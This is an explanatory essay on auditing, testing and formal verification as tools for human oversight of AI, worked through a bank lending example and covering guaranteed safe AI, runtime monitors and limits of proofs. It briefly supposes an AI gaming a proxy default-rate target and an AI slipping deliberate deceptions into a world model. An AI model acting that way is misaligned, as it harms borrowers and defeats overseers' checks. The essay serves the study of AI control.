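# Auditing and formal verification as means of human oversight of AI

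## Two routes to assurance about an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to know what it does, judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, and stop or correct it in time. Banks, hospitals, public agencies and AI developers need it because somebody has to answer for the decisions their systems make or suggest.

There are two main ways to gain assurance about an AI system. One is auditing, which means investigating the finished system for unwanted behaviour or aims by testing it and examining its internals. The other is formal verification, which means stating mathematically what the system must or must not do and then proving that it complies. According to *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), verification became an established method in fields such as hardware, security protocols and distributed computing.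 Researchers adapted it to neural networks much more recently.

### Knowing, judging and intervening

Scholars define human oversight in different words but agree on most of the substance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate human activity in which overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene if necessary, and observe the effects of their intervention. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it more briefly as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene.

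Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions an overseer has to meet: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone with a broken stop button lacks causal power, and someone whose job of watching self-driving cars is so dull that attention inevitably drifts lacks self-control. Audits and proofs mainly affect epistemic access and can't provide the other three.

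Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The European Commission counts credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages among the high-risk uses. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

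As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind anyone. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no change to the article's wording, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as those with their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

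Legislators cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. So a bank that wants to know what evidence would satisfy Article 14 has no official standard on oversight to consult.

Formal authority to override a system achieves little by itself. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. In its account of the study, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

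One plausible reason is that discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, so a single recommendation rarely reveals it. Gaube and colleagues therefore want a separate layer of overseers to review aggregate results over days or weeks. They also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### The same loan decision in two systems

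How much an overseer can know depends heavily on how somebody built the system. In a symbolic system, explicit rules, logic or program code fix the behaviour. In a learned system, the behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusted to fit data. Consider a bank that wants to automate small loans. A symbolic version might consist of six lines, where the first line that applies decides the case:

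1. If the applicant is under 18, refuse.
2. If the applicant missed a loan payment in the past year, send the case to a loan officer.
3. If monthly debt repayments, with the new loan included, exceed 40% of monthly income, refuse.
4. If the applicant has held the current job for less than six months, send the case to a loan officer.
5. If the loan exceeds €50,000, send the case to a loan officer.
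6. Otherwise, approve.

A reviewer with no training in programming can see which facts affect the decision and which, such as postcode, do not. She can trace any refusal to a line and change that line. She may also notice that an applicant who missed a payment and whose repayments would take up 90% of income goes to a loan officer instead of being refused, because line 2 comes before line 3. The bank may or may not have intended this. She needs data beyond the rules themselves to judge whether 40% is a sensible limit, or whether line 4 affects people returning from parental leave more than others.

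For the learned version, the bank trains a neural network on the records of past loans. A neural network is a long calculation in layers: each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on the result, often after replacing negative values with zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang print a toy example, with no particular application in mind, that is small enough to write out. With inputs x₁ and x₂, it computes

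- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, h₁ + 3h₂) and h₄ = max(0, −h₁ + 2h₂)
- y₁ = h₃ and y₂ = −2h₃ − h₄

Suppose x₁ is income and x₂ is existing debt, both rescaled, and the bank approves when y₁ is larger than y₂ and refuses when y₂ is larger. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the scores are 3 and −6, so the bank approves. The reviewer can see every number in this network but needs a short deduction to find the lending policy. Neither h₃ nor h₄ can be negative, so y₁ never falls below zero and y₂ never rises above it. The refusal score can therefore tie with the approval score but never exceed it, so a bank using this network would never refuse anyone.

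That network has four hidden units. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can find the models' policies by reading those weights. This is why people call such systems opaque or "black boxes", even when every weight is visible.

Learned models are not always opaque. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) presents a learned lending model that people can read as a whole. Its developers trained it on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features that each have a plain meaning. They argue that most learning algorithms, including readable ones, perform about equally well on this kind of data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends more broadly that high-stakes decisions be made with models people can read directly, because an after-the-fact explanation of an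 opaque model is a poor substitute. This advice seems to me persuasive for a bank in most cases, but it is harder to follow for brain scans, where the inputs are pixels that have no plain meaning individually.

The law also treats the two lenders differently. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), points to recital 12 of the AI Act, under which systems that only execute rules written by people should fall outside the definition of an AI system. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't apply to the six lines above. Symbolic systems as a class are not exempt, because those that draw inferences from encoded knowledge do count as AI systems, according to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*.

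### Four kinds of evidence

A formal specification states in mathematical language what a system must or must not do. One for the bank might require that no applicant whose repayments exceed 40% of income receives automatic approval. The proof that the six rules meet this specification has three steps. First, only line 6 approves anyone. Second, a case reaches line 6 only if lines 1 to 5 did not apply. Third, if line 3 did not apply, repayments are at most 40% of income. The conclusion holds for every possible applicant.

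A stronger specification is that every applicant above 40% is refused. The applicant with the missed payment is a counterexample, so this specification is false. Both results are useful to an overseer, because a counterexample shows exactly where to look.

For neural networks, Kwiatkowska and Zhang state the task in a general form. Given a network f, a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs, the claim to prove is

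for all x: if x meets the precondition, then f(x) meets the postcondition.

The precondition determines which inputs the proof covers, and these may be very few. A common choice is local robustness, the claim that the network's answer stays correct for every input within a small distance of one given example. In one dashboard photograph, turning a single pixel green changes a network's reading of a traffic light from red to green. A robustness proof for that photograph would rule out such a change within the stated distance, but it would not cover a photograph of the next junction.

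A verifier is a program or procedure that produces or checks proofs. It can certify a claim, return a counterexample, or fail to reach a conclusion. It is sound if everything it certifies is true of the mathematical object it received. A sound verifier is also complete if it always reaches a conclusion.

Soundness guarantees that a proved statement is true of the mathematical object, but not that it holds at the bank. The proof about the 40% limit assumes that the income on the form is the applicant's real income. If the applicant lied, the theorem is still true, but the loan is still bad. The specification, the assumptions, the checker and the hardware must all be right for the proof to mean anything in practice. Together they form the trusted base.

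A behavioural test, also called a black-box test, uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A tester submits invented or historical applications to the network and compares the decisions, for example after changing only the applicant's sex. This requires no access to the weights and no formal specification, and it can catch faults that nobody thought to specify. The results directly cover only the cases tested, and testers cannot test every possible case. With 23 features of only ten possible values each, there are 10²³ different applicants, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about three million years. If the tested cases are a fair random sample of those the system will meet, testers can estimate how often it fails, but they still cannot rule out a rare failure.

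White-box inspection means examining a model's weights or internal activity. Interpretability methods are a form of audit because they translate that activity into terms people can understand. An inspector of the lending network might look for an internal value that tracks the applicant's sex, even though the bank never supplied that information. If she finds one, she has reason to worry about untested applicants, because the same mechanism may operate on them. But her evidence also comes from the cases she examined, and it depends on her reading the value correctly. If she finds nothing, the network may have no such value, or she may have looked in the wrong place.

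A proof supports a claim about every input it covers, while a test or an inspection supports a claim about the cases examined and allows some inference about others. The proof's claim is logically stronger but not always more useful. For example, a theorem that covers only tiny changes to one application form may be less useful to a regulator than a thousand well-chosen tests.

### What a proof may be about

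People use the phrase "verified AI" for at least three different achievements, and an overseer learns something different from each.

A proof may be about the model itself. The bank might seek a proof that, for any applicant within stated ranges, a higher income with everything else unchanged never turns an approval into a refusal. The proof would hold every time the bank ran those exact weights, but the bank would need a new one after retraining.

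A proof may instead be about one output of the model. Suppose a language model drafts the repayment schedule for an approved loan. A short program can check that the instalments repay the sum at the agreed rate, and the bank can then rely on the schedule without trusting the model. The same applies when a model writes software or a mathematical argument and an independent checker confirms it. Each output needs its own check, and the method works only where someone can state formally what a correct output is. This is easy for a repayment schedule, but nobody has a formal statement of what makes an applicant deserve a loan.

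Engineers can also prove properties of the software around the model. The bank could leave the network unchanged and add a runtime monitor, a component that checks each output while the system runs and blocks any that breaks a rule. Here the monitor would block any approval for a minor or for someone above the 40% limit. Engineers can prove that no forbidden approval gets past the monitor, whatever the network computes, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. But the proof doesn't cover how the network treats the applicants the monitor lets through, so the network could still discriminate among them.

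Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to go even further and prove claims about a system's effects on its surroundings. Such proofs require a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world outside it.

The six-line lending program is easy to oversee. One employee can read its rules, prove the necessary properties in a few minutes, and edit a line if the bank dislikes the result. A large language model is harder to oversee because it has billions of weights, takes inputs in ordinary language, and produces outputs that may trigger other software. Which evidence lets people keep control, of which systems, and under what conditions?

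## What a proof about an AI system can establish

Some researchers believe that mathematical proof is the only way for people to stay in control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do the impossible. If people could make a particular harm impossible, they would not need to know what the AI was trying to do.

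This is a very high standard. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" meant that the laws of physics would rule the harm out, not that a judge would be persuaded. The proofs about the six-line lending program establish much less, because they cover only the application form and the decision.

### Proof-carrying code

The central tool in this plan is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis for simple properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Producing such software requires finding an algorithm that does the job, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave most of this work to AI. People would keep control of the specification,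 with AI helping them spot omissions, and AI would not write the program that checks the proofs.

Hardware would enforce the rule. Processors would run only code that had a valid proof, and "provable contracts" would control other dangerous equipment. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a device acts. It could stop a DNA synthesiser from making a sequence that lacked a safety proof, or shut down AI chips once their supply of short-lived digital permits ran out.

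Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software people finally run will mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Developers would train neural networks and then extract what the networks had learned into code. A bank, for example, would train a network on past loans, turn its policy into readable rules, and discard the network. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are special only in how well they learn. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit code will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Wherever the code falls short, developers will have a strong incentive to keep the opaque network.

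The plan also depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes time proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker that can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. An overseer would therefore need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the AI system or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that AI could not yet verify code well enough for their purposes. AI has since become much better at finding machine-checked proofs, so the main doubts now concern what the proofs are about.

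"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" calls its path the "only" one because of Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, a statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful and hostile AI may well find.

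For a finite machine on its own, this is correct in principle. Someone could list every state the machine can reach and check each one, and the list would be the proof. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a safe system may have a proof that no one ever finds. The argument is weaker still for properties that involve the outside world, because then the violation only has to occur in some world that the axioms allow. If a model of traffic lets pedestrians jump in front of a car at any moment, no proof can show that the car never hits anyone, but this tells us little about how often it would.

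### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed these ideas into a broader and more cautious framework, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The **world model** should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.
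- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk society accepts, and ideally people would settle this by collective deliberation.
- The **verifier** shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

One simple way to write the resulting claim is

for every world w that the world model allows: the probability in w that the system breaks the specification ≤ δ.

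A formal proof that the system can never break the specification is the case δ = 0.

The bank can prove that the lending program never automatically approves an applicant above the 40% limit without using a world model, because this claim concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. To prove that at most 3% of approved borrowers default within a year, the bank also needs a model of how borrowers' jobs, incomes and interest rates may change, since that claim is about what happens after approval.

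Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator ranks low, a causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics ranks higher still. People are hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of things a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring the proof to hold for each of them.

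Specifications vary just as much in how easily they can be written formally. A rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to formalize, but a rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is hard, because "harm" is vague and depends on many facts about the person receiving the advice. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous external concept like harm must be incomplete.

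People can specify a measurable substitute instead, but a capable system may satisfy the substitute without achieving what people wanted. Suppose the bank specifies a low default rate in the first year. A system that searches for ways to meet this target could offer loans with tiny repayments in the first year and ruinous ones in the second. A proof that the system meets the target would still be valid, even though borrowers would be worse off.

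The framework still has an advantage over testing for human oversight, because a regulator can read the specification and the world model and challenge either of them before anyone deploys the system. When a system has only passed tests, many of the corresponding assumptions stay implicit in the choice of tests.

### The scale of verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers, from level 0 to level 10. The table applies their scale to the bank's neural network.

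| Level | What the verifier does | Example for the lending network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | The bank relies on the developer's word |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | Staff try applications that occur to them |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | Every bank uses the same applications, so a regulator can compare results |
| 3 | Fills test templates at random | A program generates pairs of applicants who differ only in sex |
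| 4 | Searches for failures using outputs alone (black-box fuzzing) | A program chooses each new application in light of earlier decisions |
| 5 | Also uses internal activity (white-box fuzzing) | The program tries to activate units that earlier tests left inactive |
| 6 | Would cover every input if it ran forever | The search would eventually reach every possible application |
| 7 | Combines eventual full coverage with white-box fuzzing | The search starts with the most suspicious applications |
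| 8 | Also bounds how much it has covered so far | After a day, the bank knows how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | The true probability is no higher than the stated one, which is zero for a formal proof |
| 10 | Also gives a proof that people can read and check | An employee follows the argument line by line |

Ordinary tests fall on levels 1 to 3, and fuzzing on levels 4 and 5. Levels 6 and 7 are much weaker than they sound, because a search that would cover everything in infinite time may cover almost nothing before the bank has to decide.

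According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10, but their formal definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit. An overseer who hears that a system is "guaranteed safe" should therefore ask which kind of guarantee it has.

They add that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people can trust a short checker without reading the proof. This is reasonable if the overseer only wants to know whether the claim is true. But someone who reads the proof about the 40% limit also learns that line 3 of the program is essential and shouldn't be deleted. A machine-made proof of a million lines gives the same certainty but much less insight into how to correct the system.

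The scale covers only the verifier. A bank could have a level 10 proof of a useless specification, or a level 10 proof that relies on a false description of the economy.

### When the world model is wrong

A footnote in the framework shows how quickly errors in the world model can weaken a guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, obeys the specification for n steps in the world model. Suppose also that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy should obey the specification in reality with probability at least

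(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The assurance is only about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake and the model is right 99.9% of the time at each step. Reaching 99% assurance over 1,000 steps would require a per-step error rate of about one in 100,000.

The figure of 0.37 is a minimum, because an error in the model may do no harm. The formula also requires the chance of an error to stay below 0.001 at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If people know only the average chance at each step, the errors could fall in different runs, so that every run contains one. The guaranteed minimum is then 1 − nε, which here is zero.

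People have to estimate ε by comparing the world model with observations, because they cannot get it from the proof. A proof about real outcomes therefore depends on testing.

One response, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as an option, is to verify the system only for a short period and require a new verification before it continues. In the example above, the assurance over ten steps is 99%. Over a hundred such periods in a row, it falls back to 37%, unless people use the breaks to correct the model or to stop a system whose surroundings no longer match the model.

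### From the bank's intention to the borrower's life

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, distinguishes four things that formal methods have to connect. A property is something that should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system does, an implementation carries it out, and reality is what people care about. For the bank, the property might be that it never lends to people who cannot afford to repay. The specification limits repayments to 40% of income, the implementation is the code, and the reality is whether borrowers can pay their bills.

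A proof about the lending program shows only that the code meets its specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that adding a world model has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort analysing specific threats directly.

Proponents of the framework reply that every method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. A self-driving car's clean test record, for instance, is good evidence of safety only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the tests. This is a fair response to anyone who thinks testing avoids the need for assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a proof are more likely to be true, or that writing them all down is worth the effort.

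Andrew Dickson made one of the most substantial cases against the proposals in a 2024 essay. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, quotes and answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson expects five limitations, at least in the near term:

1. Proofs will cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods, not the world itself.
2. The most serious AI threats are too complex to model.
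3. Nobody will have sufficiently detailed data about the starting conditions.
4. AI will not help enough with models and specifications until AI is already very dangerous.
5. Guarantees about physical machines will require intensive and continuous inspection of those machines.

Dickson illustrates the gap between software and the world with the Perseverance Mars lander, where proofs covered the onboard software but not the landing.

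Ammann replies that an approximate model can still be reliable, as long as it errs in a safe direction. A prediction that the temperature will be exactly 43 degrees will usually be wrong, but the proof may need only a prediction that it will stay below 50, which may always be right. The same approach reduces the data needed about starting conditions, because people need to know only a range.

Suppose the bank assumes that no borrower's income will fall by more than 30% in the coming year. Someone whose repayments take up 40% of income today would then pay at most 40/0.7, or about 57%, of income. The bank can therefore prove that this borrower's repayments will stay below 60% of income without predicting what that income will be. But the assumption is false for borrowers who lose their jobs. If the bank widens the range to include an income of zero, the proof fails for every loan. Cautious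 models can therefore produce sound guarantees, but a model can be so cautious that nothing useful can be proved with it.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further than Dickson, arguing that proving an AI system safe is impossible even if the system is safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof may become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are accurate for the conditions in which current AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This seems to answer the worry about new physics. A more pressing difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that the laws of physics are not enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws.

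### How much the proofs would have to cover

Much of the dispute arises because proponents have made claims of very different strength. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would refuse to produce designs unless they were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that the function of about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown.

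A much narrower proposal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the easier applications. If a biosafety board supplies the list of forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and nobody has to simulate a human body. Such a proof would show only that the machine will not make the listed sequences, and others could still be harmful.

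Ammann describes a possibility between these two. Scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no combination lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is too hard to do at present. It would not cover other kinds of harm, such as a toxin that doesn't need to enter a cell.

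Ammann says that some critics misunderstand the framework, which promises neither complete safety nor a solution to every AI risk. It might guarantee, for example, that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1%. This is a good defence of the 2024 framework, but the stronger claims do appear in the 2023 proposal, which described harm as impossible and proof as the only path.

Ammann also accepts limits on where the framework applies. It suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is also not a promising way to build safe chatbots, which are among the most widely used AI systems, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation.

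Dickson agrees that AI will help with finding proofs but thinks that models and specifications are harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to help there too, by drafting parts of a model and producing surprising cases that reveal mistakes. Ammann would not automate the work completely, because an AI system could introduce errors or deliberate deceptions into the model. Human experts would have to be able to audit the result. Even if AI can write a model of a national power grid in an afternoon, people can't rely on it until experts have reviewed it.

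### Whether this is the machine in the proof

A proof about a physical machine applies to a design. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches that design, down to the wires and transistors, with no manufacturing defects or backdoors. Someone using an AI system over the internet cannot even see the machine.

Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which would show that a proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has changed it since. This would stop a company from showing a regulator the proof for one version of its software while running another. Ammann acknowledges that it would work only if people can trust the chip that performs the authentication.

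That trust is hard to justify by mathematics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a chip with a hidden component that gathers electric charge each time a program uses a rare instruction, and eventually opens a backdoor. They want hardware that erases its secret keys when its sensors detect tampering, as well as protected factories and supply chains.

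Dickson's point about inspection therefore largely holds. Better hardware could reduce the number of things people have to inspect, but someone would still have to check how the trusted chips were made.

### Rice's theorem

Another objection would apply even if people had a perfect model of the world and perfect hardware. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explains and answers the argument in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021).

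If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever perform some unsafe action, it could also tell whether any program that does not itself perform that action finishes. For any such program A, we can write a new program that runs A and then performs the action. The new program is unsafe if and only if A finishes, so checking the new program for safety would also determine whether A finishes.

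But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. If one existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code, then ran forever if the answer was "finishes" and stopped if the answer was "runs forever". The answer would be wrong either way, so neither the procedure nor the safety checker can exist.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but not proofs about particular programs. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is entirely predictable. The lending program is also easy to verify, because it has six lines and no loops.

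Engineers can therefore avoid the problem by writing programs that are easy to verify, for instance by limiting how often each loop can repeat. They can also use a verifier that sometimes fails to reach a conclusion, and refuse to run anything it does not certify. They will reject some safe programs this way, but will never accept one that breaks the specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs in unpredictable ways, and CSER answers that engineers could build the machine so that it does not. This would be a real restriction, since AI agents already write and run their own code. Engineers could let an agent run only programs that come with proofs, but the agent would lose access to useful programs that it could not verify.

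Problems that a computer can solve in principle may still take too long in practice. Young reports that even simplified forms of the task in which a system verifies the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. Computer scientists expect no method to solve NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Not every case is slow, though, and engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when they check chip designs. Young proposes adding physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

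### An incompleteness result from 2026

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a limit on verifying single decisions. Hasan encodes each decision as a string x of zeros and ones that contains the input, the system's output, and the policy the output should obey. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

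The theorem concerns any sound verifier whose proofs a computer can list one after another. For every sufficiently large number n, such a verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose the verifier could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that lists all proofs, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form for that n, and prints the x it mentions. The instructions for listing proofs might take 10,000 bits, and the number one million takes about 20 more, so the whole program would be roughly 10,020 bits long. If the verifier is sound, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that x, yet this one would. A sound verifier therefore cannot prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000.

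Gregory Chaitin published essentially this argument in 1974, without the policy. The contradiction doesn't depend on the policy, so P(x) could just as well be "x contains an even number of ones".

The theorem Hasan relies on shows that a fixed verifier cannot prove both that a decision obeys the policy and that its encoding is highly complex. An overseer needs only a proof that the decision obeys the policy, so the theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all decisions that obey the policy once their complexity exceeds a given bound.

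Suppose a loan applicant types a million random characters into the comments field. This makes the encoded application extremely complex, but the six lending rules ignore the comments. A computer can apply the rules to the form, and the record of that calculation proves that the decision complies. The verifier cannot prove that the comments have no shorter description, but the bank does not need that proof.

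The conclusion does hold for some policies that no computer can check for every program, such as a requirement that a program written by an AI never performs an unsafe action, however long it runs. Any fixed sound verifier will fail to verify some programs that meet this requirement. But this already follows from the fact that no algorithm can decide which programs finish, so Kolmogorov complexity adds little.

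Hasan recommends having AI systems attach a proof to each output, rather than building a verifier that can recognise every acceptable output. Attaching proofs cannot overcome the claimed limit, because Hasan already counts a decision as certifiable if any valid proof of it exists. The advice is still good in practice, because the AI system does the hard work of finding the proof and the overseer can reject any output that arrives without one.

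## What testing and inspection can establish

Most AI systems have no formally proven properties, so the people responsible for them rely on tests and, where they have access, on inspection. Passing every test is evidence that a system rarely fails. More tests, and tests that more closely resemble real use, can support a claim of a lower failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose the bank runs n applications through its lending network and finds no forbidden approval. If the applications are independent random draws from those the network will meet in use, and the network fails on a fraction p of them, the probability of a clean run is

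(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A bank that tests a network on 3,000 applications and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the network fails on at most one application in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 tests would reveal a failure at least 95% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

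This is often good enough for a bank. A network can process 30,000 applications quickly, and if it gets none wrong, the bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000. Deciding which answers were wrong takes longer. A short program can detect an approval above the 40% limit, but it may take a year or more to find out whether a borrower could afford the loan.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Some systems need extremely low failure rates. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. It officially excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software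 where engineers quantify every other risk.

If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to trials. Demonstrating a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours would therefore take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for a single system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. Their target was even stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

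They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

The other shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams each write a version of the program and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent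 failures would produce. At very low failure rates, nobody can even check for independence, because if shared failures occurred once every 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none.

The assumption that failures are independent matters for AI too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² cases. One of their examples is a group of models that screen for malicious inputs. Models trained on similar data may well miss the same inputs, so somebody would still have to test the group as a whole to establish that it fails that rarely.

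Littlewood and Strigini start instead from what a tester should believe. If a tester has no prior opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability of a further t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a program has run for some time without failing, that evidence alone justifies only even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure, for example, justify even odds on the next thousand. Anyone who wants even odds on a billion hours without failure must either observe a billion such hours first or have strong independent reasons to trust the program.

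A developer's good record justifies less of this trust than one might hope. After ten successes in ten products, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini didn't think proofs were sufficient either, because the formal description behind a proof may not match reality.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

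A lending network is easier to test than an autopilot because testers can run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day and processes each test in a tenth of a second could reach their target after about 16 months of testing. They warn that checking whether each answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

### When use differs from the tests

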